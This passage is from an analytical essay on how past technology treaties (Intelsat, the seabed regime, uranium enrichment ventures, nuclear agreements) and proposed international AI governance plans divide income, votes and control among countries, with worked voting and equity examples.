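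Defenders of the indices accept that the indices don't measure anyone's actual influence. Felsenthal and Machover see their main purpose as helping people design fair rules. Such rules are worth having even if members' actual influence is unequal, just as equality before the law is worth having even though some people can afford better lawyers. The indices also provide a baseline for judging how much alliances and diplomacy add to a member's formal power. Even when governments negotiate until they agree, they know who would win a vote.

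The economist Max Albert raised a more basic objection, that the indices are a branch of probability theory that political scientists can safely ignore. *The voting power approach* concedes in reply that the indices make no predictions that evidence could refute, but argues that ignoring them would be unwise. Leech (2003), in *The utility of the voting power approach*, objects that Albert overlooks their different uses, and distinguishes measures of formal power from measures of how members actually vote.

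Assuming that votes are random is easiest to defend for rules that will last for decades, since nobody knows which issues will arise or who will be allies by then. An AI treaty might have to last that long, but some divisions among its members are already easy to predict. Negotiators could therefore calculate each member's power twice, first with random votes and then with the United States and China on opposite sides. If a country's vote often changes the outcome in the first calculation but not in the second, that country should ask for something besides votes.

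## What did earlier technology treaties give in income and in control?

States that bargained over powerful new technologies in the past often had to settle separately who would gain and who would make the decisions. The table compares agreements and proposals on communications satellites, deep-sea mining, uranium enrichment and nuclear weapons. Some of these shared little money, so "income" here includes benefits in kind, such as satellite service or nuclear fuel.

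| Arrangement | Income | Control | Did the deal hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat, 1964 terms | Returns in proportion to investment | A US majority, with allied consent needed for 14 kinds of decision | Yes, until new terms replaced it in 1973 |
| Intelsat, 1973 terms | Returns in proportion to investment, which followed use | At most 40% of the votes for the United States | Yes, until privatisation in 2001 |
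| Seabed regime, 1982 terms | Mining charges and technology for other states | A council of 36 states | No, almost all industrial countries stayed out |
| Seabed regime, 1994 terms | Charges in line with mining on land | Blocking power for groups of states | Yes, but without the United States |
| Eurodif (Iran's stake) | A right to a tenth of the fuel | None over deliveries | No, Iran got no fuel |
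| Urenco | Profits for the owners | Unanimity among three governments | Yes |
| Baruch Plan | Peaceful uses of atomic energy | An international authority, with no veto over punishment | Never agreed |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Access to peaceful technology | Inspections, with weapons only for five states | Mostly |

### Intelsat under American control

The International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, or Intelsat, built and owned the first global system of communications satellites. In 1962, the United States created a private company, COMSAT, to lead the project. Two years later, the United States agreed on interim terms with Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European states.

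Each member of the global communications satellite system had a quota, which set its share of the costs, ownership, returns and votes. The annex to the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists 61.0% for the United States, 8.4% for Britain, and 6.1% each for France and West Germany. On the estimated cost of $200 million, the United States owed $122 million through COMSAT, and Britain owed $16.8 million. A member couldn't trade votes for more income, because the same quota set both.

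New members could take no more than 17% in total, and existing members' quotas would shrink in proportion. The US share could therefore fall no lower than about 50.6%. (Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) gives an initial US share of 60.1% and a minimum of 50.5%, which don't match the annex.) COMSAT also managed the system from day to day.

If the members couldn't agree unanimously, a majority of the votes cast decided most questions, so the United States could win alone and the other members' votes couldn't change the result. The others also couldn't hold a meeting without the United States. But fourteen kinds of decision needed 12.5 votes in addition to the largest member's. These included the type of satellite, budgets, large contracts, launches, user charges and COMSAT's pay as manager.

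The European members had 30.5 votes between them, while Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5. The United States needed 12.5 votes besides its own, which it could not get if all the Europeans refused. However, after sixty days the requirement fell to 8.5 for choosing the first global satellites and for the budgets, contracts and launches of the early phases. The United States could then go ahead without any European support if Canada, Japan and Australia all agreed. According to Forethought, it had insisted on including those three countries as a counterweight to Europe.

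Intelsat's partners got satellite service, a return on their investment and the right to own ground stations. They could also use inventions made under Intelsat's contracts in Intelsat's satellites without paying royalties. Their companies got a share of the contracts only if their bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery time. The technology-sharing rules excluded rockets, which could also carry nuclear warheads.

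European governments had considered threatening to build a rival system, but they lacked the technology. They also had reasons to like weighted voting. Slotten (2015), in *International Governance, Organizational Standards, and the First Global Satellite Communication System*, points out that this voting system favoured Western Europe over most of the world, and that Britain looked to the IMF as a model. Countries that didn't join could still lease channels, so they could use the system for telephone calls without buying a vote.

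The United States could have built a satellite system alone, but it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and a system imposed by one country would not have served that purpose well. It also wanted satellites that could serve developing countries, although a system connecting only rich ones would probably have been faster to build. These two aims made the early technical decisions more valuable to the United States than later ones. In return for control over those early decisions, it promised to renegotiate the terms.

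### Why the United States gave up its majority

The renegotiation began in 1969. The interim terms would stay in force until the members agreed on new ones, so the United States could have kept its majority by letting the talks fail. But members could leave at three months' notice, and a satellite telephone call needs a ground station at both ends, so a system that other countries had abandoned would have been worth much less to COMSAT.

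In *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (Seavey, 1985), the former chairman of the US delegation says that COMSAT's managers saw the change as inevitable. Intelsat had 69 members when the talks began and 79 when they ended, and most of them wanted it to become less American. COMSAT also expected other countries' use of the system to grow faster than its own, which would reduce its share anyway. The deal took 27 months to reach, and a compromise from Japan and Australia provided the breakthrough. Washburn was defending a deal he had negotiated, and he recalled that COMSAT's chairman at the start of the talks seemed to take it as a personal defeat.

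The new terms, set out in the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations, 1981), took effect in February 1973. Each member's investment share followed its use of the system, but no one could cast more than 40% of the votes on the Board of Governors. The cap didn't apply to investment, so the United States could keep its full share of the returns while giving up some control.

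Suppose the United States had 52% of the investment and twenty other governors represented the rest. The United States would lose 12 percentage points of the votes, and each of the others would gain 0.6. A governor with 1% would then have 1.6%, and one with 10% would have 10.6%. Sharing the excess equally therefore helped the smallest members most in proportion to their shares.

A substantive decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors, however few votes they had. With 40% of the votes, the United States could prevent approval by the first method but not by the second, since 18 other governors on a board of 21 could outvote it. It had therefore lost its veto and needed three other governors on its side to block a decision reliably.

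Developing countries got a better chance of a seat on the Board, because up to five regional groups, each with at least five small members, could send a governor regardless of how much they had invested. Each state also had one vote in an Assembly, which had few binding powers over the business.

COMSAT lost management of the system more slowly. It stayed on as manager under a six-year contract, and then Intelsat's own director general took over. Even then, the director general had to contract out as much technical work as practicable. Other delegations had wanted to take charge sooner, but they accepted a later date that they could rely on.

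Members could also build their own satellites. The United States had wanted a single global system, while Europe had wanted the option of a regional one. Under the compromise, a member planning a separate international system had to consult the Assembly. The Assembly would judge whether the system would cause Intelsat significant economic harm, but it could only make recommendations.

Even a recommendation could matter to Europe, which depended on American rockets. A letter published by the US State Department describes a dispute over what would count as a negative finding. One view was that if only 50 of 80 states supported a European satellite, short of the two-thirds needed to approve it, the vote would automatically count as a negative finding. The answer affected what the United States had promised Europe it would do in such a case.

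The United States launched the Franco-German satellite Symphonie in 1974, only on the condition that its owners not use it commercially. The dispute over those terms had already helped persuade European governments to approve their own rocket, Ariane, in 1973. These governments could vote on Intelsat's launches, but not on whether the United States would launch a separate European satellite.

In the 1980s, the United States itself wanted separate systems. US regulators approved private competitors to Intelsat, and Washburn pointed out that the government could let them go ahead even if the Assembly objected. Intelsat had about 110 members by then, but it couldn't punish the United States for ignoring their objections. Pelton (2025), a former Intelsat official, also traces the opening of the market to deregulation in that decade.

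Competition from other satellites and fibre-optic cables forced Intelsat to cut its prices. The end of the Cold War also removed much of the US government's reason for supporting it, and its members privatised it in 2001. The deal had lasted a long time by then, but the partners' say over Intelsat became less valuable once the United States could do the same business elsewhere.

### A guaranteed seat on the seabed

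The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea offered other countries income from seabed mining and some control over it before anyone had a working industry. The deep ocean floor holds metals such as nickel, copper and cobalt, and the convention declares those outside national waters the common heritage of mankind. It set up an International Seabed Authority to license mining and share the proceeds.

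Under the 1982 terms, a company would propose two sites of similar value, and the Authority would keep one, either for developing countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise. The company would also pay for what it mined. If it chose the simplest payment scheme, it would owe 5% of the value of its metals for ten years and 12% after that. On a mine producing $100 million of metals a year, it would pay $5 million a year at first and $12 million a year later.

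The United States objected mainly to the rules on control and technology. Mining companies might have to sell their technology to the Enterprise if it couldn't buy an equivalent on the open market. A review conference could eventually approve changes that would bind the United States without the Senate's consent. President Ronald Reagan also demanded that the country's role in decisions reflect its economic interests and contributions. The final text reserved a place on the 36-member Council for the largest consumer of the metals, probably the United States, but one vote in 36 couldn't block most decisions.

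The convention passed by 130 votes to 4 in April 1982, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it and later refused to sign. Most other industrial countries stayed out as well, which left the Authority without the companies and money it needed.

A new agreement in 1994 gave the United States much of what it had asked for. Companies no longer had to hand over technology, and states no longer had to finance the Enterprise's first mine. Payments had to be in line with those for similar mining on land. The agreement also reserved a Council seat for the state with the largest economy when the convention took effect in November 1994, which was the United States. It would keep the seat even if another economy overtook it.

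The agreement also divided the Council into four voting chambers. If the Council can't reach a consensus, a substantive decision needs two-thirds of the votes, and a majority of any chamber can block it. The largest consumers have a chamber of four, so the United States would need the support of two of the other three members to block a decision. Developing countries also have a chamber that can block decisions.

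The United States would have had its own veto over financial matters. Until the Authority can fund itself, the five largest contributors to its budget have seats on its Finance Committee, which decides by consensus.

Even so, the United States has never joined. It signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate has not voted on it, and in 2012 enough senators said they opposed it to ensure its defeat. Some objected to sending royalties to an international body, and others to giving such a body any authority over Americans. The United States also had a good disagreement point in bargaining, because it already enjoyed many of the convention's benefits without being a member. Other countries generally respected the same navigation rights either way.

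Developing countries gave up the technology transfer before the United States was bound to anything. In return, most other industrial countries joined. But in April 2025, President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining in international waters under US law, outside the Authority. Commercial mining there had not yet begun, so the countries that had bargained over the royalties since the 1970s had none to share.

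The US government accepted the revised terms but a minority of senators didn't, so it would be too simple to conclude that the United States values control for its own sake. A foreign negotiator who has satisfied the president may still have to satisfy a third of the Senate, whose members can want something quite different.

### Two ways to share enriched uranium

Most nuclear power stations run on enriched uranium, and the plants that make the fuel can also make material for bombs. In the 1970s, two European ventures shared the work in different ways. France led Eurodif and hosted its plant. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands formed Urenco.

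Iran joined Eurodif in 1975, after Sweden withdrew. It owned 40% of a Franco-Iranian company that owned 25% of Eurodif, which gave Iran an indirect stake of 10%. It also lent about $1 billion for the plant. In return, it expected to buy about a tenth of the fuel.

After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government cancelled much of the country's nuclear programme and stopped its payments. When it later asked for fuel, France refused. The two governments settled their financial dispute in 1991, and Iran recovered the loan and interest, about $1.6 billion in all. Iran remained an indirect shareholder but never received any enriched uranium.

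Iran's claim to money was therefore more durable than its claim to fuel. Iran could pursue the debt through courts and arbitrators and be paid years late with interest. But a power station needs its fuel on time, and no court could make France export uranium to a government it distrusted. Iranian officials have since used the episode to argue that the country needs its own enrichment plants.

A seat on Eurodif's board would probably not have helped Iran, because the French government controlled exports and could have stopped a shipment the board had approved. A country that has a contract with an AI company but no promise from the company's government is in much the same position.

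The governments that founded Urenco set out their control over the company in a treaty they signed at Almelo in the Netherlands in 1970. A Joint Committee with one representative from each government supervises the company's technology transfers, security and safeguards against military use. It decides unanimously, so each government has a veto.

These vetoes don't depend on who receives the profits. The British and Dutch governments each came to own a third of Urenco, and German energy companies owned the rest. The German government owns no shares but has the same veto as the other two. In the late 1970s, the Netherlands used its position to press for stricter safeguards before Urenco supplied fuel to Brazil, although Germany badly wanted the sale.

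The arrangement has lasted more than fifty years. One reason may be that all three countries have enrichment plants, so each government has part of the business within reach of its own police and courts. A partner that broke the treaty would risk losing access to the other plants. Iran had nothing comparable to withhold once it had lent its money.

Urenco also shows the danger of sharing secrets. The three governments could veto sales, but that power didn't prevent theft. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer who worked for a Dutch subcontractor in the early 1970s, took centrifuge designs home and used them in Pakistan's weapons programme.

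The two companies differed in their partners' political relations as well as in whether a partner had a veto, so comparing them doesn't isolate the veto's effect. They made the same product in the same decade, but Urenco's governments were military allies throughout, while Iran had a revolution and then fought a war against Iraq, which France armed. With a friendly government in Tehran, Eurodif might have delivered the fuel, and a hostile government in one of the three Urenco countries might have broken that company up.

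### Two bargains over nuclear weapons

The United States proposed a much larger transfer of control in June 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. Its representative, Bernard Baruch, told the United Nations that an international authority should own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, from uranium mines to the plants that made bomb material. The authority would inspect other sites and spread the peaceful benefits. Once the controls worked, the United States would give up its bombs.

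Baruch added that no country should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. With a veto, the permanent members of the Security Council could protect themselves, which would make the inspections much less useful. Dean Acheson, whose committee had drafted an earlier version of the plan, thought this condition added little, because punishing a great power would mean war and a vote would not make that any easier.

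The Soviet Union rejected the plan. It wanted states to ban and destroy atomic weapons first and discuss inspections later, and it insisted on keeping its veto. In December 1946, the UN commission on atomic energy approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote illustrates the risk that majority voting posed to the Soviet Union. Every permanent member would formally lose its veto over punishment, but the United States could expect to be in the majority.

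The order of events made the offer worse for the Soviet Union, which would have had to open its territory and stop its bomb programme while the United States still had weapons. Even after the United States disarmed, its scientists would know how to build more. The Soviet Union was like the follower in the earlier example, which closes its programme and then has to trust the leader. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

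Stalin might have refused any plan that prevented him from getting a bomb. In that case, restoring the veto would not have saved the deal, and the dispute over voting was partly a pretext.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, required less. It let the five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 keep them. All other members promised not to acquire any and accepted inspections. In exchange, they got a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five would negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

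In the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, mainly in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology. These countries can vote on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out the inspections, so they have some control over how the system works. They have no control over the arsenals of the five countries the treaty recognizes as nuclear powers. Each of those five can also block amendments to the treaty, so a majority of members can't vote to end their privileged position.

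Almost every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its members made it permanent in 1995. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within little more than a decade. Nine are known or believed to have them today. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 before testing a bomb in 2006.

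It's hard to tell how much the promise of technology contributed to this record, because many countries had an ally's protection, no serious nuclear programme, or good reason to fear the American reaction. Access to civilian technology may even have made restraint harder. Matthew Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, found that countries receiving peaceful nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially when they faced security threats.

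Members' access to technology also proved less secure than the limits they had accepted. India tested a device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Exporting countries then tightened their controls, especially on enrichment technology, even for members that had kept their promises. In 2008, the same exporters made an exception for India, which had never given up its weapons. Members could legally leave the treaty at three months' notice, but for most of them leaving would have been a poor way to get more technology.

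### How far do these cases apply to AI?

These four technologies aren't a random sample. They are famous partly because governments wrote down detailed terms for income and control, and including quiet bargains that collapsed before anyone drafted a treaty might change the conclusions. The cases also overlap, since the United States was central to three of them and the Cold War influenced nearly all of them. They can show that an arrangement is possible, as Urenco does for a control right without shares, but not how often it would work or whether the voting rules made a deal last.

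Some differences would make an AI agreement easier to reach. Forethought points out that the United States depends more on its allies for AI than it did for satellites, particularly on Taiwan's chip factories and the Dutch company that makes their most advanced equipment. These allies could therefore ask for more than Europe got in 1964. The gains may also be much larger. Forethought puts the satellite communications market at about $23 billion a year and the AI market at more than $600 billion.

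A similar agreement over AI is also harder because private companies own most of the hardware and lead the research, whereas governments had developed much of the satellite technology and all of the rockets. AI also has more military uses than communications satellites, so a leading country has more to lose by sharing it.

Inspecting AI would also differ from inspecting nuclear programmes. Nuclear inspectors can measure uranium and count centrifuges, and even then they have missed secret plants. Computing centres are large and use a lot of power, but a trained model is a file. A member could copy it and leave the original intact, so inspectors might have nothing to count. Khan needed years and a national programme to turn stolen designs into enriched uranium, while a thief with enough chips could run a stolen model almost immediately.

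The largest difference between the satellite agreement and one over AI may be whether the leader's advantage is shrinking or growing. In 1964, everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. The United States could control the early decisions and give up some of that control later without losing much, and the Europeans could accept poor terms because they expected to renegotiate from a stronger position. If an AI leader expects its lead to grow, it has less reason to promise a renegotiation, and the others have less reason to wait for one.

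The 1973 formula would also work differently for AI. Suppose an AI project ties each member's investment to its share of use and caps its votes at 40%. If the leader's share of use falls from 50% to 30%, the cap soon stops limiting its votes. But if its share rises from 50% to 80%, it has to provide 80% of the capital with only 40% of the votes, and every further advance gives it more reason to leave and build the next system alone.

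## How do proposed AI projects and treaties divide equity, votes and access?

Researchers have drafted plans for countries to build advanced AI together, share its benefits or stop developing it. Under "Intelsat for AGI", governments would own a joint project. Under "open global investment", people and governments around the world would buy shares in AI companies. "Chips for Peace" would offer countries benefits in return for accepting safety rules. A draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would halt progress towards superintelligence. All four are still proposals, and they divide income and control very differently.

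### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives exact shares for a joint project, though it is marked as work in progress. It defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can.

The project would have nine founders. Five are the members of the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to the supply of chips. Members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project without its approval.

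| Who holds the equity | Share | Does it carry votes? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear |
| Other investors, who buy in stages | 23% | Only if the investor is a country |

A country is in good standing if it has stopped training frontier models and hasn't attacked members, for example by hacking them. It doesn't have to join or invest. Half of the 10% would go to these countries in equal amounts, and half in proportion to their populations. Suppose 195 countries qualified and the project paid out $1 trillion a year. China would receive about $9 billion, Kenya about $600 million and Luxembourg about $260 million. That is about $6 per person in China, $11 in Kenya and $380 in Luxembourg. The differences arise because the equal amounts are worth more per person in small countries.

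This equity is free, so the paying investors would cover the whole cost but own only 90% of the project. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If all investors paid the same price per share, the United States would pay about $578 billion of that, the other founders $167 billion and later buyers $256 billion. The United States would save more than $400 billion compared with paying alone, but would give up 48% of the returns.

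The United States would give up much less control. Most decisions need a simple majority, so it could make them without anyone else's support. On those decisions, the other investors would have only a right to income.

### Who could block a major decision?

Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). These decisions include which AI company does the work, what limits to set on the values developers give the model, and when to deploy it or release its weights. The table assumes that all equity carries votes and that the eight smaller founders have equal shares of about 1.9% each.

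| Who supports the decision | Votes | Founders in favour | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 52% | 1 | No |
| United States and all eight other founders | 67% | 9 | Yes |
| United States and seven other founders | 65.1% | 8 | Only with another 1.5% from outside |
| United States and five other founders | 61.4% | 6 | Only with another 5.3% from outside |
| United States, four other founders and all outside investors | 92.5% | 5 | No |
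| Everyone except the United States | 48% | 8 | No |

The United States has a veto, and any four other founders can block a decision together. The four chip suppliers are just enough to do this, as are the four smaller members of Five Eyes. The outsiders have 33% of the votes, slightly less than the third they would need to block a decision that all the founders support. But if one founder dissents, the others need outside votes, so a group of small countries could ask for something in return.

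In practice, the eight founders would probably have unequal shares. If New Zealand had only 0.3%, the United States and the other seven could reach two-thirds without it. New Zealand might also not have a seat on the board of governors, which is open only to countries with more than 1% of the investment. China and India wouldn't get seats from their free equity either, since each would receive about 0.9%.

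The assumption that all the equity carries votes matters even more. Companies can invest but can't vote, so every share they buy raises the countries' voting shares. If companies bought the whole 23%, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, enough to reach the required two-thirds on its own. The same would be true before anyone had bought the 23%, if unsold shares didn't count.

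The main proposal requires six of the nine founders to agree, so founders other than the United States would still have a say. The draft treaty attached to it omits this condition and requires only two-thirds of the votes. Under the draft treaty, the United States could therefore end up making every major decision alone, including changes to the treaty. Allies considering this plan should insist on the founders' rule before they argue about percentages.

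They might also want a longer list of major decisions. The list omits budgets and the prices users pay, both of which needed allied consent under the 1964 satellite agreement. An American majority could set low prices for access to the models, which would help American businesses and reduce the dividends of investors elsewhere.

Forethought thinks the United States might accept the plan because it would share the costs, attract foreign talent and secure American chip supplies. The other countries could also threaten to withhold chip-making equipment or build a rival project. These threats might not need to be very credible, since the plan leaves the United States in control of most decisions. Forethought suggests the other countries form a coalition before they approach Washington.

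Under Forethought's proposal, China could invest but not be a founder, because Forethought presumes the United States would refuse to accept it as one. Taiwan wouldn't be a founder either, to make it easier for China to join. As a member, China could buy frontier chips and would have votes in proportion to its equity.

The 23% stake may not be enough to make China stop its own programme. Suppose China values that programme at 20 out of a total of 100, like the follower in the earlier example. If it bought the entire stake and saw an 80% chance that the United States would honour the deal, the stake would be worth 18.4 to it, before subtracting what it paid for the shares, so it would do better to keep its programme.

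The plan tries to change this by cutting off all AI-related trade with countries that keep training frontier models. If losing that trade reduced the value of China's programme from 20 to 10, China would gain by joining as long as the shares cost less than 8.4. But a country that joins only because the alternative has become worse has little loyalty to the project. If a country refuses to join, exclusion gives it another reason to steal model weights, although Forethought hopes the project's benefits will discourage theft.

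Under Forethought's proposal, the founding countries would negotiate permanent terms within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. The other countries could therefore be bargaining with the United States when it is strongest. To guard against an American takeover, Forethought proposes placing half of the computing power outside the United States, giving every founder access to kill switches, and dividing the encrypted model weights among the founders.

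### Open global investment

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a model based on companies rather than a treaty. One or more companies would develop AGI and sell shares to people, funds and governments around the world. The host government, probably the United States, would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them or tax away their profits. Bostrom regards the present situation as an imperfect version of this model and doesn't claim a high level of conviction in the model.

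A company could separate income from control by issuing several share classes. In one illustration, every share earns the same profit, but class A shares carry one vote each, class B shares 10 and class C shares 1,000. Anyone could buy class A shares. The other classes might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, and the company could give class C shares to its founders and other key parties.

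Suppose a company issues 1,000 shares in the following proportions.

| Class | Number of shares | Share of profits | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 90% | 7.6% |
| B | 90 | 9% | 7.6% |
| C | 10 | 1% | 84.7% |

Bostrom suggests that each country might be allowed to own up to 20% of the company. If China bought 200 class A shares, it would receive 20% of the profits but only 1.7% of the votes. If it accepted the framework and bought all 90 class B shares and 110 class A shares, it would still receive 20% of the profits, but its voting share would rise to 8.6%. The company could therefore reward cooperation with votes without paying out more money. Bostrom also suggests that the United States could offer countries the right to buy class C shares if they help it restrict exports to rivals.

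Even a large number of votes would give shareholders only limited control. The US government could stop the company from selling a product or training a more advanced model. Bostrom sees this as a kind of dual veto, since both the company and the government would have to approve important steps. If several companies were competing, one company's shareholders could also vote against a dangerous product, and another company could still sell it. Votes would matter more if there were a single AGI company, but there would also be more to gain from controlling that company.

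Foreign governments would have some influence besides their shares. They could regulate AI products sold in their own countries, put diplomatic pressure on the US government and, as a last resort, seize data centres on their territory.

Bostrom argues that ownership would be less unequal under open investment than under a US government project. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 when one person owns everything. If all Americans owned equal parts of a national project and nobody else owned any, the coefficient for the world would be about 0.96. He estimates the coefficient for global share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92.

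This is a fair comparison of income, but it barely covers control. In the example above, whoever held the ten class C shares would have more than four-fifths of the votes. Many ordinary investors own shares through funds, whose managers vote for them. Three of these managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about 25% of the votes in S&P 500 companies. Bostrom compares this to citizens electing representatives, but people usually choose a fund for its returns rather than for how it votes.

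Taxes also favour the host country. At the current federal rate of 21%, a company with profits of 100 would owe the US government 21. A foreign government that had paid for 20% of the shares would have a claim on only 15.8 of the remaining 79. Bostrom acknowledges that this gives other countries a reason to prefer an intergovernmental project.

Some readers objected that the model would give enormous fortunes to founders and early investors who, in their view, had made the world more dangerous. He replied that governments could still tax such fortunes more heavily, for example by adding 10 percentage points to the rate on gains above $1 trillion, as long as this didn't amount to confiscation. Investors may find it hard to tell which taxes would count as confiscation. A foreign investor's income right also becomes less secure as the government keeps more freedom to tax the profits later.

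A rival country might invest because it could buy shares without giving up its own AI programme. Suppose China has a 20% chance of winning the whole 100 through its own programme, and an American company will win otherwise. Suppose also that China owns 20% of that company and thinks there is an 80% chance that the United States will honour its claim.

- If China stops its programme, its shares are worth 0.8 × 20 = 16.
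- If it continues, it gets 20 on average from its programme. It also gets 12.8 from its shares, because the American company wins 80% of the time. The total is 32.8.

China therefore has good reason both to invest and to keep racing. If racing carried a risk of losing everything, and stopping removed that risk, China would stop only if the risk were above about 51%. Bostrom accepts that shares alone wouldn't make rivals abandon their programmes today. He hopes the shares would make the race slightly less urgent and give wealthy and powerful people in rival countries something to lose from a conflict.

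The United States would also have to welcome investment it now restricts. A government committee can block foreign investors from buying even a significant minority stake in a sensitive company, or limit their votes and access to information. Officials worried about Chinese influence over AGI would probably use these powers, and China would expect them to.

The model's main advantage is that it needs no new treaty. Companies could begin selling shares to more investors immediately, under property laws that courts already understand. Bostrom also thinks a visible stake may reassure people more than a hope that the winners will be generous. The model works best for those who can afford shares. People in poor countries would depend on governments, charities or other organisations to buy shares for them.

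### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), a later proposal by the Windfall Clause's lead author, would give countries benefits but no equity. The plan is modelled loosely on the bargain over civilian nuclear technology. Members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and preventing non-members from undercutting the rules. The United States and its allies could enforce the bargain because they contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain.

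The benefits could include subsidised access to frontier models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing power, training or cash. O'Keefe wants the countries that receive these benefits to take the lead in deciding which ones would make the agreement attractive. This would give them influence over the initial agreement, but the proposal has no formula for their votes in later decisions.

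An international organisation would negotiate safety standards, and each member would write them into its own laws. Experts from the organisation and other members would check compliance. O'Keefe doubts that states would let an international body regulate their AI industries directly. National regulation would let countries with an AI industry keep control over it. Kenya would have the same authority, but because it has no frontier developers, it would rely on the United States to regulate the companies whose models Kenyans use.

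Providing benefits as continuing access protects an agreement better than handing over chips or model weights, but it gives recipients less protection from the provider. O'Keefe warns that a country might accept chips or model weights, then leave the agreement and keep them. Suppose a member receives chips worth 30 and could gain another 10 by breaking the rules. It could leave with 40. If it instead received access worth 3 a year for ten years, it would gain 10 by leaving after the first year but lose 27 in future access, so it would stay. But the provider could then cut off access, as the United States did with Mythos and Fable.

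US rules on access to chips can also change quickly. In May 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described a US rule that divided countries into three groups for access to advanced chips. Close allies would face almost no restrictions, countries such as China and Russia would be unable to buy the chips, and most other countries would fall in between. The rule hadn't yet taken effect, and the Trump administration already intended to replace it. The countries in the middle group had no vote on the rule or on the decision to replace it. Chips for Peace would be worth more to them if it limited such changes, and O'Keefe suggests procedures to restrain powerful members from acting alone.

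O'Keefe leaves open whether China could join. The United States and its allies might see little reason to admit it while they control the supply of chips. But if China builds its own supply chain, it could sell chips to countries the agreement excludes, and O'Keefe thinks China's absence would seriously weaken the agreement. China can therefore improve its terms by investing in chips before joining. As a member, it would gain access to the other members' hardware and some assurance that their AI was safe. In return, it would have to regulate its own developers and help deny chips to others, and the proposal would not guarantee it a veto.

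### A halt run by Washington and Beijing

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement whose main benefit to countries is that no member builds a superintelligence that might kill everyone. This benefit cannot be paid out as a dividend. The halt could last for decades, until researchers know how to build such a system safely.

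The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, a thousandth of the threshold in the draft treaty for Intelsat for AGI. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in 2025, took about three times the agreement's limit. Members would also have to stop research that makes general AI more capable, but people could keep using existing models.

A country would benefit from the halt even if it didn't sign, so some might leave the sacrifices to others. The draft therefore normally allows members to sell AI chips to each other, under monitoring, but not to non-members. Members could also pressure non-members with sanctions, and eventually use stronger measures to disrupt a dangerous project.

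An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, and it would make decisions by consensus, so each would have a veto.

- **Raising the limits.** Neither country could permanently relax the training limits alone, so the veto protects the halt.
- **Tightening them in an emergency.** The head of the agreement's technical body could act immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both countries approved it.
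- **Approving medium-sized training runs.** Inspectors from both countries would have to give written approval for any run above 10²² operations, wherever it took place.
- **Inspecting a suspicious site.** Both countries would have to agree, so either could block an inspection on its own territory.

The last rule looks like a serious weakness, because the two countries most able to build superintelligence could each refuse a special inspection. The draft relies on other sources of evidence, including constant monitoring of declared data centres, whistleblowers and the two countries' intelligence agencies. If one country blocked an inspection, the other would have reason to worry.

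Other countries would have far less control. A Brazilian laboratory would need approval from the United States and China for a medium-sized training run, while Brazil would have no say over an American one. Brazil could request an inspection, and the Council could invite it to join a debate and see sensitive information, but Brazil would have no vote. Only the Council's members would have to fund the budget.

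Scher and colleagues expect that other powerful countries might negotiate their way onto the Council, but would prefer to keep it small so that it can act quickly. If Britain and India joined with vetoes, lifting the ban would become harder, but so would ordering an inspection or keeping an emergency limit in force.

The draft doesn't divide profits. Companies could keep their data centres and keep earning money from existing models, most of which wouldn't belong to the countries that joined later. This makes India's worry that safety rules will freeze the gap in capabilities especially relevant. A fund for countries without frontier developers might make the halt easier to accept, but it wouldn't give them a vote.

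China would get the same veto as the United States while still behind in AI, and it could buy chips that US export controls now deny it, as long as they were for permitted uses. The United States would give up its lead, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. But both countries would have to approve transfers of chip-making equipment between members, so the United States could continue to keep the best equipment from China.

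The country that is behind may find the halt easier to accept. Suppose the United States expects 80 units of income from the race and 50 from a halt, while China expects 20 from the race and 30 from a halt. China gains from the halt even if the race carries no risk of catastrophe. If the United States counted a catastrophe only as the loss of its 80 units, it would halt only if the risk were above 37.5%. Scher and colleagues think even a 10% risk of extinction is unacceptable, since far more than income is at stake. Their proposal depends on leaders coming to share that view, and they don't think the political will exists yet.

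### What would a rival have to give up?

The table compares what the four plans offer and what they would ask of China.

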